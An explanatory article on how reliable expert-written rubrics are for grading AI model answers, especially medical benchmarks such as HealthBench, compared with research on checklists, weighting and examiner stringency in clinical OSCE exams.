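# Reliability of Expert-Written Rubrics for Grading AI Model Behavior

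## What is rubric-based grading, and why compare it with a clinical exam?

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a grader uses to score a response or performance. Teachers mark essays with rubrics, and AI developers now use them to score the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Rubrics are useful when a question has no single right answer. Software can check the solution to an equation, but medical advice to a worried parent is harder to check because several different replies might be good and a fluent one might be dangerous. Experts therefore write down what a good reply contains and which mistakes it should avoid, and a grader checks the reply against that list. In most AI evaluations, the grader is itself a language model.

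Medical schools have scored people in much this way since the 1970s. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, students complete a series of short timed tasks while examiners mark them on set forms. Researchers have spent decades measuring how much examiners differ and what the forms miss, whereas the evidence on AI rubrics goes back only a few years. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the term "rubric" to educational measurement and dates the shift to explicit criteria for language models to around 2023.

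### From an answer to a score

Suppose a person tells a chatbot that they have had chest pain for an hour and asks what to do. That message is the prompt, and the chatbot's reply is the response. A physician has written five criteria for this prompt and given each a point value. The table shows how three responses would score.

| Criterion | Points | Response meeting A, B and D | Response meeting B, C and D | Response meeting B, C, D and E |
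|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Says to call emergency services now | +10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Says not to drive | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C. Names possible causes | +3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D. Uses plain language | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E. Makes a false medical claim | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Total, out of 20 | | 17 | 10 | 2 |
| Score | | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The grader reads the prompt, the response and one criterion, marks the criterion "met" or "not met" with no half credit, and then moves on to the next. In *Autorubric*, a software framework for this kind of grading, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) recommend sending the model grader a separate request for each criterion, because a good impression on one point can otherwise influence the verdict on another.

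The example is invented, but the arithmetic is that of HealthBench, the best-known medical benchmark of this type. If w is the number of points on a criterion, and z is 1 when the response meets it and 0 when it does not, then:

score = (sum of w × z over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive w)

Deductions count only in the numerator, so a response that meets every positive criterion and makes no error scores 1. A response "meets" a criterion with negative points when it makes the error described. For example, a response meets criterion E if it contains a false claim.

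*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the two stages of the official HealthBench scoring procedure. First, each conversation receives a score, which can be negative. The model's overall score is then the average of these scores, clipped to between 0 and 1. Each conversation has equal weight, regardless of how many criteria it has.

Evaluators clip scores at different points. Rao and Callison-Burch clip the score of each response, and *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on a cancer of the upper throat, sets a floor of zero for each question. For example, a response to the chest-pain prompt that met only criterion E would score −8/20, or −0.40. Averaged with the response that scored 0.85, it gives 0.225 under the official procedure, but 0.425 if the evaluator first raises the negative score to zero. Clipping before averaging hides how bad the worst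 answers are, so two published scores may not be comparable even when they come from identical verdicts.

The scoring is also compensatory, so points on one criterion make up for failure on another. The response that meets B, C and D never tells the person to call an ambulance, yet it still gets half the points. How many points a response loses for an omission depends on how the physician wrote the rubric. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a HealthBench case in which a clinician asks about a patient with hemophilia, a clotting disorder, whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is dropping. The rubric gives 10 points for an instruction to call for help in the first sentence or two, takes away 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help, and gives 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor.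 Ravichandran and colleagues were testing their own company's medical assistant, which mentioned fluids but neither told the clinician to call for help nor gave a dose. It scored −3 out of 25, or −0.12. Leaving out the emergency call lowered the score by 20 points, because the response missed the 10-point reward and also received the 10-point penalty.

Conjunctive scoring gives credit only when a response meets several requirements together. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases, each with 30 unweighted criteria. A response that meets fewer than 10 criteria gets no credit, and credit rises with each further criterion. The researchers based the threshold on physicians' own written answers to a sample of the cases, which met 10.19 criteria on average. But any ten criteria count, so a response could reach the threshold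 on minor points and miss the urgent one.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and was built with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. OpenAI created it partly because older medical benchmarks had stopped being informative. Those benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, often from doctors' exams, and Ethan Goh, who directs an AI evaluation group at Stanford, pointed out that models were scoring close to 100% on them.

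Most of the conversations are realistic simulations. OpenAI produced them by generating text with models and by having people try to provoke bad answers, and then selected for difficulty. They range from a single message to several exchanges, and the users include patients and clinicians. Each ends with a message from the user, and HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model's task is "to provide the best possible response to the user's last message." GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grades the responses. OpenAI checked its grades against those of physicians, who did not always agree with each other.

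Each conversation has its own rubric, with a median of 11 criteria according to Zheng and colleagues. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which used HealthBench questions to audit the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, gives two examples. A response earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. About 30% of the criteria in the portion of HealthBench used for the audit described content to avoid.

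OpenAI grouped the conversations into seven themes, such as responding under uncertainty and emergency referrals, where the chest-pain prompt would belong. It grouped the criteria into five "axes", or kinds of quality. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of a public re-implementation, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% context awareness, 8% communication quality and 4% instruction following. A model's total therefore depends more on how much of the expected content it covers than on any other quality.

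Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 consensus criteria recur across conversations. These describe important behaviors on which physicians agreed strongly. Of the 5,000 conversations, the 3,671 with at least one consensus criterion form a separate version of the benchmark, HealthBench Consensus, which Inspect Evals recommends to users who want less noisy results. Another version, HealthBench Hard, has 1,000 conversations on which models from 2025 did badly.

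### Rubrics in 2026

HealthBench is one of many rubric benchmarks. A survey by Chen and colleagues lists 28, in fields well beyond medicine. PRBench covers law and finance, with criteria from 182 professionals. LexRubric has 12,337 criteria for Chinese legal questions. PaperBench divides the reproduction of a machine-learning paper into 8,316 items that a grader can score separately. In medicine, ClinConsensus has 75,000 criteria, more than HealthBench, while NPCBench has 1,726 criteria for 103 questions about a single disease.

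Newer designs also differ in how they compute a total score. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes two of them. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases drawn from the questions clinicians ask, and it adjusts scores for response length because longer responses can influence automated grading. PhysicianBench tests whether a model can work inside an electronic health record. A run succeeds only if it passes both the automatic checks on the record and a rubric for reasoning and documentation.

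Developers now use rubrics to train models as well as evaluate them, and the same list of criteria can serve both purposes. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, and the developer adjusts it to make highly rewarded ones more likely. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum of criterion scores, which is the numerator of the HealthBench formula.

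### The objective structured clinical examination

Before the OSCE, a medical student's clinical final usually consisted of examining a few patients, one as a long case and the others as short cases, and two examiners judged the student's performance. Critics objected that the result depended on which patients and examiners the student happened to get. *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* (Gleeson, 2026), a history by one of the people involved, describes a widely felt worry about this "luck of the draw" and notes that the physician John Stokes had recommended checklists in 1974 to make marking more reliable.

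In 1975, Ronald Harden and colleagues in Scotland published an exam format in which students moved around stations in a hospital ward, spending five minutes at each. With 16 stations, the exam took 85 minutes, and every student faced the same tasks. At one station a student might listen to a patient's heart. At the next, the student answered questions about the findings and could not go back. Harden's group separated the tasks because students who saw the questions first could have used them as a guide to what to examine. The worry that a scoring form might tell candidates what to do therefore dates back to the original exam.

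The early forms look much like an AI rubric. One form, for a station on the pulse and a heart valve, had nine items to mark yes or no, including "Felt the radial pulse in both limbs" and "Counted the rate with a watch". This is a checklist, a rubric of separate items that the examiner marks as done or not done. A later version allowed for steps that the student attempted but did not carry out properly, and added a five-point scale for general proficiency. Such a scale is a global rating, the examiner's overall judgement of a performance or of a few broad aspects of it. *Significance of experts' overall ratings for medical student competence* describes global ratings as a more recent addition to station checklists. That may be true of their wide use, but the idea already existed in 1975.

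Gleeson calls the 1975 publication a preliminary report and dates the first exam called an OSCE to June 1977, when more than 100 final-year surgery students in Dundee went through 20 stations in one morning. The full name and the acronym appeared in print in January 1979, in a paper by Harden and Gleeson. Gleeson claims credit for the name and part of the design, so the account of who deserves credit rests partly on one participant's testimony. The exam has clearly spread, with almost 3,200 publications on it in PubMed, the main index of medical research. But one examiner told Gleeson that working through checklists amounted to "intellectual boredom", and the body that runs the United States licensing exam dropped its own multi-station test of clinical skills after the pandemic.

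Many stations use a simulated patient, also called a standardized patient, who is trained to present the same history and symptoms to each candidate. This removes a source of luck, because real patients tire, change their story or recover. The rest of the format has changed little. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan and Khan, 2025) reports on two exams that 93 students took at a Saudi medical college. Each exam had ten six-minute stations. Examiners filled in a checklist during the task and gave a global rating from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent) at the end. At nearly every station, a single examiner marked each student.

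### How far the comparison holds

The parts of an OSCE correspond closely to those of rubric-based grading. The candidate corresponds to the model under test, the station to the prompt, the examiner to the grader, and the simulated patient to the text of the conversation, which is the same for every model. In both settings, experts decide in advance what deserves credit, and somebody else usually applies their decisions. Both are therefore likely to have some of the same problems, such as disagreement over what belongs on the checklist or rubric, or a good performance that earns no credit because the list doesn't cover it.

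Some differences between AI evaluations and OSCEs do affect the statistics, however. An AI evaluation has far fewer candidates than an OSCE and far more tasks. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) compared eight recent models on 610 mental-health conversations, and all of them scored between 0.568 and 0.627, whereas the students' marks in one of Khan and Khan's exams ranged from 49.5% to 93%. Crude marking is enough to separate candidates who are far apart, but when they are as close as these models, small inconsistencies in grading can change their order. A reliability figure from a class of students therefore does not carry over to an AI evaluation.

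OSCEs and HealthBench also use graders differently. A student in an OSCE meets a new examiner at most stations, so one harsh examiner affects only part of the total. In HealthBench, a single model marks everything. Its stringency, or general tendency to mark harshly or leniently, has little effect on a ranking because the same grader marks every model. A more specific bias, such as a preference for long answers, does more damage because it enters every score and adding prompts will not average it out. HealthBench-Psych uses a panel of three model graders, which helps only to the extent that the three do not share the bias.

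The tasks also differ somewhat. An OSCE examiner can watch a student take a pulse or respond to a patient's distress, whereas HealthBench grades a single written reply, with no further response from the user.

The last and perhaps most important difference is that a developer can have a model attempt the same prompt many times, score every attempt with the rubric, and adjust the model toward whatever scored best. Medical students also find out what examiners look for and practice it, but they sit a given OSCE station only once and can't train on the form so directly. Findings about students who study to the checklist can therefore suggest what kinds of problems may arise with models, but they are probably a poor guide to how large those problems will be.

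### Reliability, validity and how researchers measure them

Reliability is the extent to which scores would stay the same with different graders, tasks or occasions. Validity is the extent to which the evidence supports what people take a score to mean. If ten physicians all agreed that the chest-pain response without the emergency call earns 10 points out of 20, the score would be reliable across graders. Their agreement would not establish its validity, because it would not show that 0.50 fairly describes advice that could leave someone at home with a heart attack.

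Percentage agreement is the share of verdicts on which two graders agree. It is easy to understand, but it often overstates reliability because graders also agree by chance. If two graders each answered "met" at random nine times out of ten, without reading anything, they would agree on about 82% of verdicts.

Kappa, or Cohen's kappa, corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

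kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two careless graders would score 0. Rao and Callison-Burch had two language models grade the same research reports and found 78.5% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.53, because the models would have agreed on roughly 54% of the verdicts by chance. Agnoli and colleagues compared an automatic scorer of web pages with human coders and found 84% agreement and a kappa of 0.68.

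The intraclass correlation (ICC) is used for numerical scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between candidates; the rest comes from graders and other error. *Integrating iHEC into standardized residency training for chronic disease management* reports an ICC of 0.88 between assessors for young doctors who took a four-station OSCE on high blood pressure. The same graders would produce a lower ICC if the candidates were nearly equal, because the measure depends on how much candidates vary.

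Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, or how far scores on the parts of a test rise and fall together across candidates. It tends to be higher when students who do well at one station also do well at the others, and when there are more stations. Khan and Khan report 0.85 and 0.81 for their two exams and give 0.7 as the usual minimum. Alpha does not measure agreement between graders. With one examiner per student at a station, an unusually low mark could come from a difficult task or a severe examiner, and alpha does not distinguish between these causes.

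## Do experts agree on what a rubric should contain?

A score can be misleading even when graders apply the rubric perfectly. If two graders agree on every criterion for the chest-pain prompt, their scores will match. But both scores would be different if another physician had written the rubric and left out a criterion or given the emergency call 6 points instead of 10. Measuring agreement between graders doesn't detect this kind of error because they all use the same rubric. To detect it, researchers need several experts to write or review a rubric independently.

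### Which items belong on the list

Frank (2006) reports in *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* that doctors who write OSCE checklists often disagree about what to include and how much weight to give each item. Frank thought the disagreement was worst for physical examinations, where opinions depend on tradition, specialty and where a doctor trained. Exam developers rarely explained how they settled these disputes. In a review of 29 OSCE papers that Frank cites, only 41% described how the checklist was developed, and only three papers reported using published evidence.

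Boulet, van Zanten and colleagues (2008) measured the disagreement in *Checklist Content on a Standardized Patient Assessment*. Five physicians independently reviewed all 215 checklist items from 11 cases in an exam that foreign medical graduates once had to pass before training in the United States. They rated each item as essential, indicated but not essential, or neither. "Indicated" meant that a doctor would use the question or examination to work toward a diagnosis. All five considered 167 items (78%) at least indicated. They were unanimous on 82% of the questions about the patient's history but only 68% of the physical examination items, which fits Frank's account. In one case, a 30-year-old man with chest pain, all five endorsed only 13 of the 19 items.

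Five physicians reviewed the checklist items, and kappa between pairs of them averaged 0.21. This is low partly because they accepted most items, which made chance agreement high. But they also differed in how strict they were, with one rejecting 36 items and another six. All five had helped to develop exams of this kind, and a committee had already discussed the checklists, so physicians writing checklists from scratch would probably agree less.

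However, the disputed items had little effect on scores. When Boulet and colleagues dropped the 48 items without unanimous support, the average score rose from 64.4% to 66.4%. The old and new scores had an average correlation of 0.92, and the reliability of an 11-case exam barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. But the two scores shared most of their items, so they were bound to correlate. The researchers tested only removing items and did not examine what the committee had left out. No candidate had taken all 11 cases, so they could not tell whether dropping the items would have changed who passed.

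Experts seem to agree much more when they review a finished rubric for an AI benchmark. For *PRBench* (2025), the law and finance benchmark, an independent expert reviewed each rubric and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. But reviewers can accept most items and still have a kappa of about 0.2. In the older study, the physician who rejected 36 items accepted 83% of the list, and the one who rejected six accepted 97%. A reviewer may also accept a criterion they would never have thought to write.

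### Thoroughness and length

Experts can easily settle a dispute over which items to include by including them all. This produces a thoroughness checklist, which gives credit for everything a careful doctor might ask or examine. A shorter alternative drops many routine questions and keeps only the items that help a doctor choose between competing diagnoses. For example, asking a patient with chest pain whether it gets worse with each breath can help distinguish a heart problem from inflammation of the lining of the lungs.

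Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) compared the two approaches in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*. Faculty at four Chicago-area medical schools wrote six cases with about 20 checklist items each, and four clinicians picked out the items that affected the diagnosis. The researchers then scored 155 final-year students on both the long and the short lists. Item discrimination, or how well an item separates strong candidates from weak ones, averaged 0.28 on the long lists and 0.42 on the short ones. Internal consistency was also higher on the short lists (0.92 against 0.80). The simulated patients, who filled in the checklists, recorded the short-list items more accurately (a kappa of 0.84 against 0.75).

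The items that distinguished between diagnoses were also better at distinguishing between students. The researchers attribute this to thoroughness items, which students can perform without thinking, earning marks but revealing little about their clinical reasoning. The short lists were only slightly more dependable overall, with a generalizability coefficient of 0.533, compared with 0.504 for the long ones. Relevance ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of list, so asking experts whether each item is relevant would probably not have identified the more useful ones.

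Length alone may do less harm than the choice of items. In *Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability*, Hurley, Giffin and colleagues (2015) showed 57 emergency physicians and senior trainees four scripted videos of a student examining patients. Each observer marked two videos with a checklist of 20 core items and two with a 40-item checklist that added 20 items a panel had ranked as less important. The panel set the correct marks after watching the videos repeatedly. Observers marked 85.6% of the core items correctly with the short list and 84.5% with the long one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

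Agreement between observers did not change significantly either. But at two of the four stations, the intraclass correlation for the core items was about 0.1 lower with the longer list, and the estimates were imprecise. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a large loss of accuracy than against a loss of agreement. The longer list also led observers to grade the student 2.3% lower on the core items.

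These results differ from those of Yudkowsky and colleagues, perhaps because different kinds of people marked the checklists. Simulated patients have to play a role during the encounter and usually complete the checklist afterward from memory. Hurley and colleagues used physicians who only had to watch, and they cite earlier work in which simulated patients became less accurate as checklists got longer. A model grader that receives each criterion in a separate request doesn't rely on memory, so the length of an AI rubric is more likely to matter mainly by changing how much each criterion counts.

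### How much the weights matter

Adding criteria to a rubric changes how much the existing ones count, even if their points stay the same. In the chest-pain rubric, the instruction to call emergency services is worth 10 of the 20 available points. If the physician adds ten helpful details at 2 points each, that instruction is worth 10 of 40, and a response that omits it can score 0.75.

Experts can also choose the same criteria but weight them differently. For example, one response might give all the right advice but make a false medical claim, while another makes no error but never says to call emergency services. Both meet criteria B, C and D. The table shows their scores under the original weights and after swapping the sizes of the reward for advising the call and the penalty for the false claim.

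| Physician's main concern | Call for help (A) | False claim (E) | Response with the call and a false claim | Response with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in getting help | +10 | −8 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Harm from false advice | +8 | −10 | 8/18 = 0.44 | 10/18 = 0.56 |

Both sets of weights are defensible. A delay during a heart attack can kill, but so can a false statement about which drug to take, and the criterion does not specify how serious the false claim has to be. Changing the weights of two criteria by two points each is enough to reverse the ranking.

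The arithmetic also explains when weights matter. If x and y are 1 or 0 depending on whether each of two responses meets a criterion, then:

difference in points = sum of w × (x − y) over all criteria

Criteria on which two responses score the same don't affect which one ranks higher. Changing the size of the weights can reverse their order only if each response scores higher than the other on at least one criterion. In an exam, students who do well on some items tend to do well on others, so different weights often produce similar rankings.

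Considerable research on exams has found that weighting makes little difference to reliability or overall pass rates. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, examined the effect on individual students. They rescored a final-year exam at the University of Leeds, which had 13 stations and roughly 260 candidates, using a simpler scheme in place of the experts' weights. The proportion of candidates meeting the standard rose only from 88.9% to 89.7%, but the result changed for eight candidates, or 3.0%. Five met the standard only under the simpler scheme, and three only under the original one. Candidates below the standard had to sit 12 more stations.

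The researchers assumed that about a tenth of the class was borderline, which would make the eight students around 30% of the borderline group. The figure for an earlier class was 28%. Reliability was almost the same with the experts' weights (0.69) as without them (0.68), so no one could have told from the reliability figures that individual results would change.

The schemes differed in partial credit as well as weights. An item that originally earned 0, 1 or 4 points became worth 0, 0 or 1, so students lost their partial credit. Homer and colleagues argue that expert weighting leads to more valid decisions, and checklist scores matched examiners' overall grades slightly better when items were weighted this way. But they had no separate evidence about which of the eight students were ready to practice.

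AI benchmarks show a similar pattern. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 investment banking tasks. Bankers wrote an average of 150 criteria per task, each worth 1 to 10 points. When the researchers tried other weights, no model moved more than one place in the ranking. With so many tasks and criteria, most of the effects of weighting average out.

Differences in weights average out less when the question is which of two responses is better. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, tested this on six collections of response pairs for which the preferred response was known. They kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only the weights. In their method, a language model compares criteria two at a time, decides which matters more, and derives weights from the results. Using these weights picked the preferred response about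 1 to 4 percentage points more often than using equal weights. They tuned the method separately for each collection, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. Asking a model to assign numerical weights directly changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction.

Equal weights can cause serious errors on individual responses even if unequal weights improve grading only slightly on average. In one of their examples, a response that gives the wrong capital of France scores higher than the correct answer under equal weights because it has a heading and a friendly closing. On the chest-pain prompt, equal weights would give 3 out of 4 to both the response meeting A, B and D and the response meeting B, C and D, although only the first tells the person to call for help.

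Experts' own weights may sometimes be wrong too. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, checked weights against a measure from 1975 called the content validity ratio. If n of N panelists consider a criterion essential, the ratio is:

content validity ratio = (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

A criterion's content validity ratio is 1 when every panelist considers it essential, 0 when half do and −1 when none do. The panel consisted of five expert personas that a language model had generated and played. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, the criteria with more weight tended to have lower ratios. The model therefore disagreed with the human experts, and it may have been wrong.

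### When two clinicians write rubrics for the same case

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) studied disagreement between rubric writers on a much larger scale. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, most of them excerpts from real medical visits, with two clinicians working independently on each case. The rubrics were for grading Hyperscribe, an AI system that turns a recorded visit into entries in the patient's chart.

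A clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes that Hyperscribe had produced, and chose the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote a rubric of weighted criteria, and a model grader used it to score both notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the lowest score for the best note was above the highest score for the worst. The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed, and the researchers used 1,646, two for each case.

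This test is a sensible way to find out whether a rubric captures its author's judgement, but it does not show whether another clinician would agree. The selection it introduces also partly accounts for one of the headline results, a median gap of 83 percentage points between the best and worst notes.

To find that out, the researchers ranked ten notes per case with each clinician's rubric and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

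tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated ones have a tau of about 0. Across seven versions of Hyperscribe, the median tau between clinicians ranged from 0.38 to 0.57. Ten notes form 45 pairs, so if there are no ties, a tau of 0.38 means two rubrics order about 31 pairs the same way and 14 the opposite way.

That is modest agreement, and the study's design may have raised it. A typical rubric had only five criteria, two of which had to cover completeness and avoiding repetition. Clinicians could also start from a partly completed rubric. Inconsistent grading is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, because the model grader's scores barely changed when it graded the same note again with the same clinician's rubric. The median difference was zero and the mean was 1.54 percentage points.

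### Rubrics written by models

Shah and colleagues also had o3, an OpenAI model, write a rubric for each case from the same material. Each rubric cost about $0.02, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. The table shows the range of median tau values.

| Hyperscribe versions | Between two clinicians' rubrics | Between a clinician's and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
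| 5 to 7 | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

By the later versions, the model's rubrics agreed with clinicians' rubrics about as well as those agreed with each other. The researchers warn that this is partly due to "ceiling compression". Newer underlying models had improved the notes, and the median score rose from about 84% to 95%, with at least a quarter of notes scoring 100%. When nearly all the notes are good, small differences determine their order, and any two rankings are less likely to match. Clinicians can therefore agree less even though their judgement is as consistent as before.

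The researchers argue that ceiling compression can't be the whole explanation, because agreement between clinicians and the model rose slightly while agreement between clinicians fell. They attribute the rest to improvement in the model's rubrics. But they report only one set of 823 model-written rubrics, all from o3, so the notes changed between versions, not the rubrics. Averaging the published medians also suggests that about two-thirds of the shift came from clinicians agreeing less with each other. The shift is therefore weak evidence that the model had matched the clinicians. As the researchers note, two rubrics can also rank notes identically while emphasizing different things. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

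Model-written rubrics did far worse than human-written ones in another test. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the lists, keeping only the criteria both supported. Seven models then judged the pairs. They chose the preferred response 47% to 60% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves, and 73% to 85% of the time with the human rubrics. Each model improved by 22 to 28 percentage points.

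The main problem was that the models left out many of the human criteria. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of them. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the missing rate. The model-written rubric checks the calculation, so it favors a response that assumes 3%. Generating more rubrics did not solve the problem, but two randomly chosen human criteria were enough for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, to reach 75%.

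Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, but experts often disagree, so some may be reasonable criteria that the annotators left out. The benchmark also overrepresents pairs in which the worse response looks better, for example because it is longer or neatly formatted, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pairs.

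The two studies' results differ partly because RubricBench compares a model with a consensus of several people, while the Hyperscribe study compares it with individual clinicians who often disagreed. The tasks also differ. A model can draw criteria for a visit note directly from the transcript, but in the savings example it has to detect that something is missing.

A third option is to reuse criteria that experts have already written. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) grouped HealthBench criteria by meaning, cleaned up the groups by hand, and reduced the criteria to 29 general ones. For example, they merged a criterion about invented patient details and another about invented laboratory results into one about unsupported information. A language model then selects the relevant criteria for each new prompt, about 11 or 12 on average.

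Developers can apply the criteria to new prompts without paying physicians to write a rubric for each one. On held-out HealthBench conversations graded with physician-written rubrics, models trained with Health-SCORE performed about as well as models trained with the original prompt-specific rubrics. The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance. Developers can also put the criteria in a prompt to guide a model they have not trained, but they need to select the relevant ones. GPT-5 scored 0.597 when the prompt contained only the relevant criteria and 0.486 when it contained all 29.

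Health-SCORE loses detail about the individual case. The manual cleaning removed criteria that were too specific to generalize, which might well include "says not to drive" from the chest-pain rubric. Every remaining criterion counts for one point, so a dangerous error lowers the score no more than a minor one. The 29 criteria also come from just one of HealthBench's seven themes, tasks involving health data. The researchers could derive them only because physicians had already written the detailed rubrics.

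## How much do graders differ on the same performance?

Two graders can apply the same rubric to the same performance and still reach different scores. Suppose two physicians check a reply to the chest-pain prompt against criterion D, "uses plain language", and only one marks it as met. The other may simply have high stringency. Or a usually lenient physician may be reacting to this particular case, perhaps objecting to the word "angina" because a patient once misunderstood it. The physician may also be inconsistent, and might have marked the same reply as met a week later. A simple formula separates these influences:

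mark = quality of the performance − difficulty of the task − stringency + reaction to the case + variation between occasions

Stringency shifts all of a grader's marks in the same direction, so researchers can correct for it once they have measured it. They cannot make the same correction for a grader's reactions to particular cases, which raise some marks and lower others. To tell these reactions apart from inconsistency, researchers need the same grader to mark the same performance twice. Few studies include repeat marking, so stringency is much better understood than case-specific reactions or inconsistency.

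### Strict and lenient examiners

An examiner who gives low marks may be strict or may have met weak candidates. PACES is a clinical exam for doctors seeking membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. Two examiners independently mark each encounter, so researchers can tell the difference. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, used these paired marks to study 10,145 candidates and 1,259 examiners. Each candidate received 14 marks from ten examiners, on a scale from 1 (clear fail) to 4 (clear pass), and needed 41 out of 56 points to pass.

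The pairs also link examiners who never work together. If A gives lower marks than B for the same encounters, and B gives lower marks than C, then A is probably stricter than C. Chess rankings use similar reasoning to compare players who have never met. McManus and colleagues estimated everyone's stringency at once with a Rasch model, a standard tool in exam research:

log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = C − T − M − E

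P is the probability that a candidate gets the higher of two neighboring marks, such as a pass instead of a fail. C is the candidate's ability, T is the difficulty of the station, M is the difficulty of reaching that mark, and E is the examiner's stringency. The left side is 0 when P is 50%. Because ability, difficulty and stringency are on the same scale, the model can estimate each while adjusting for the others.

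Examiner stringency had a standard deviation of 0.33 on this scale. If a candidate had a 50% chance of passing a station under an average examiner, an examiner one standard deviation stricter would lower that chance to 42%, and one who was more lenient by the same amount would raise it to 58%.

The standard deviation was 0.87 for candidates and 0.10 for stations. McManus and colleagues attributed 87% of the total variance to candidates, 12% to examiners and 1% to stations. This total covers only consistent differences between candidates, between examiners and between stations. The model could not estimate an examiner's reaction to a particular candidate, and the researchers warn that its reliability figures are probably too high as a result.

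Correcting the marks for examiner stringency and station difficulty would have left 95.9% of results unchanged and changed the other 419. The correction would have moved 2.6% of candidates from fail to pass and 1.5% from pass to fail. The effect was small partly because each candidate met ten examiners, and strict and lenient ones tended to cancel out.

Stringency also seems to be fairly stable. McManus and colleagues estimated it separately for earlier and later rounds of the exam, and the two estimates correlated at 0.60 among examiners who had marked at least 200 candidates. Most examiners fell between the extremes that examiners often call "hawks" and "doves". Age and sex made no significant difference, and examiners who had marked more candidates were only slightly stricter. The researchers advise against asking strict examiners to become more lenient, because a constant bias is easier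 to correct than a changing one. They suggest pairing strict examiners with lenient ones instead.

### When students meet different groups of examiners

Large medical schools often run several copies of an OSCE at the same time, each with its own examiners. Each student takes only one copy, so differences between examiners cancel out only when comparing students who took the same copy. If students in one copy get lower marks than students in another, the marks alone cannot show whether the examiners were stricter or the students weaker.

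*Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2021) used video to compare groups of examiners who had marked different students at Keele University in England. Eight groups of examiners marked 113 third-year students at 12 stations. The researchers filmed a few of the students and chose four performances per station. They asked examiners to mark the films for their own station as well as the students they saw in person. Of the 96 examiners, 73 did so. Because the groups had marked the same films, the researchers could use a Rasch model to estimate the marks each group would have given to students of the same ability.

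The strictest group of graders would have given an average of 18.6 points out of 27, and the most lenient 20.5. This gap was 1.3 times the standard deviation of student ability. Adjusting for it moved the scores of 45 students (39.8%) by at least half a standard deviation, or about 0.7 points. With a pass mark of 16.0, the adjustment changed only one student's result. With a pass mark of 18.7, which many more students scored close to, it changed 18.

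These estimates are partly extrapolated, because the films supplied only 17.7% of the marks and the model assumes that each group was as strict with its other students as it was on the films. The model adjusts only for consistent differences, so it would not account for an examiner becoming stricter during the day.

A later Keele exam at two hospital sites produced a similar gap between groups, 1.85 points out of 27. Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023) report in *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)* that adjusting scores for examiner differences moved 26.9% of the students up or down the ranking by at least a tenth of the class, but changed only one student's pass or fail result. Examiner variation can therefore change a ranking substantially while barely affecting the pass rate.

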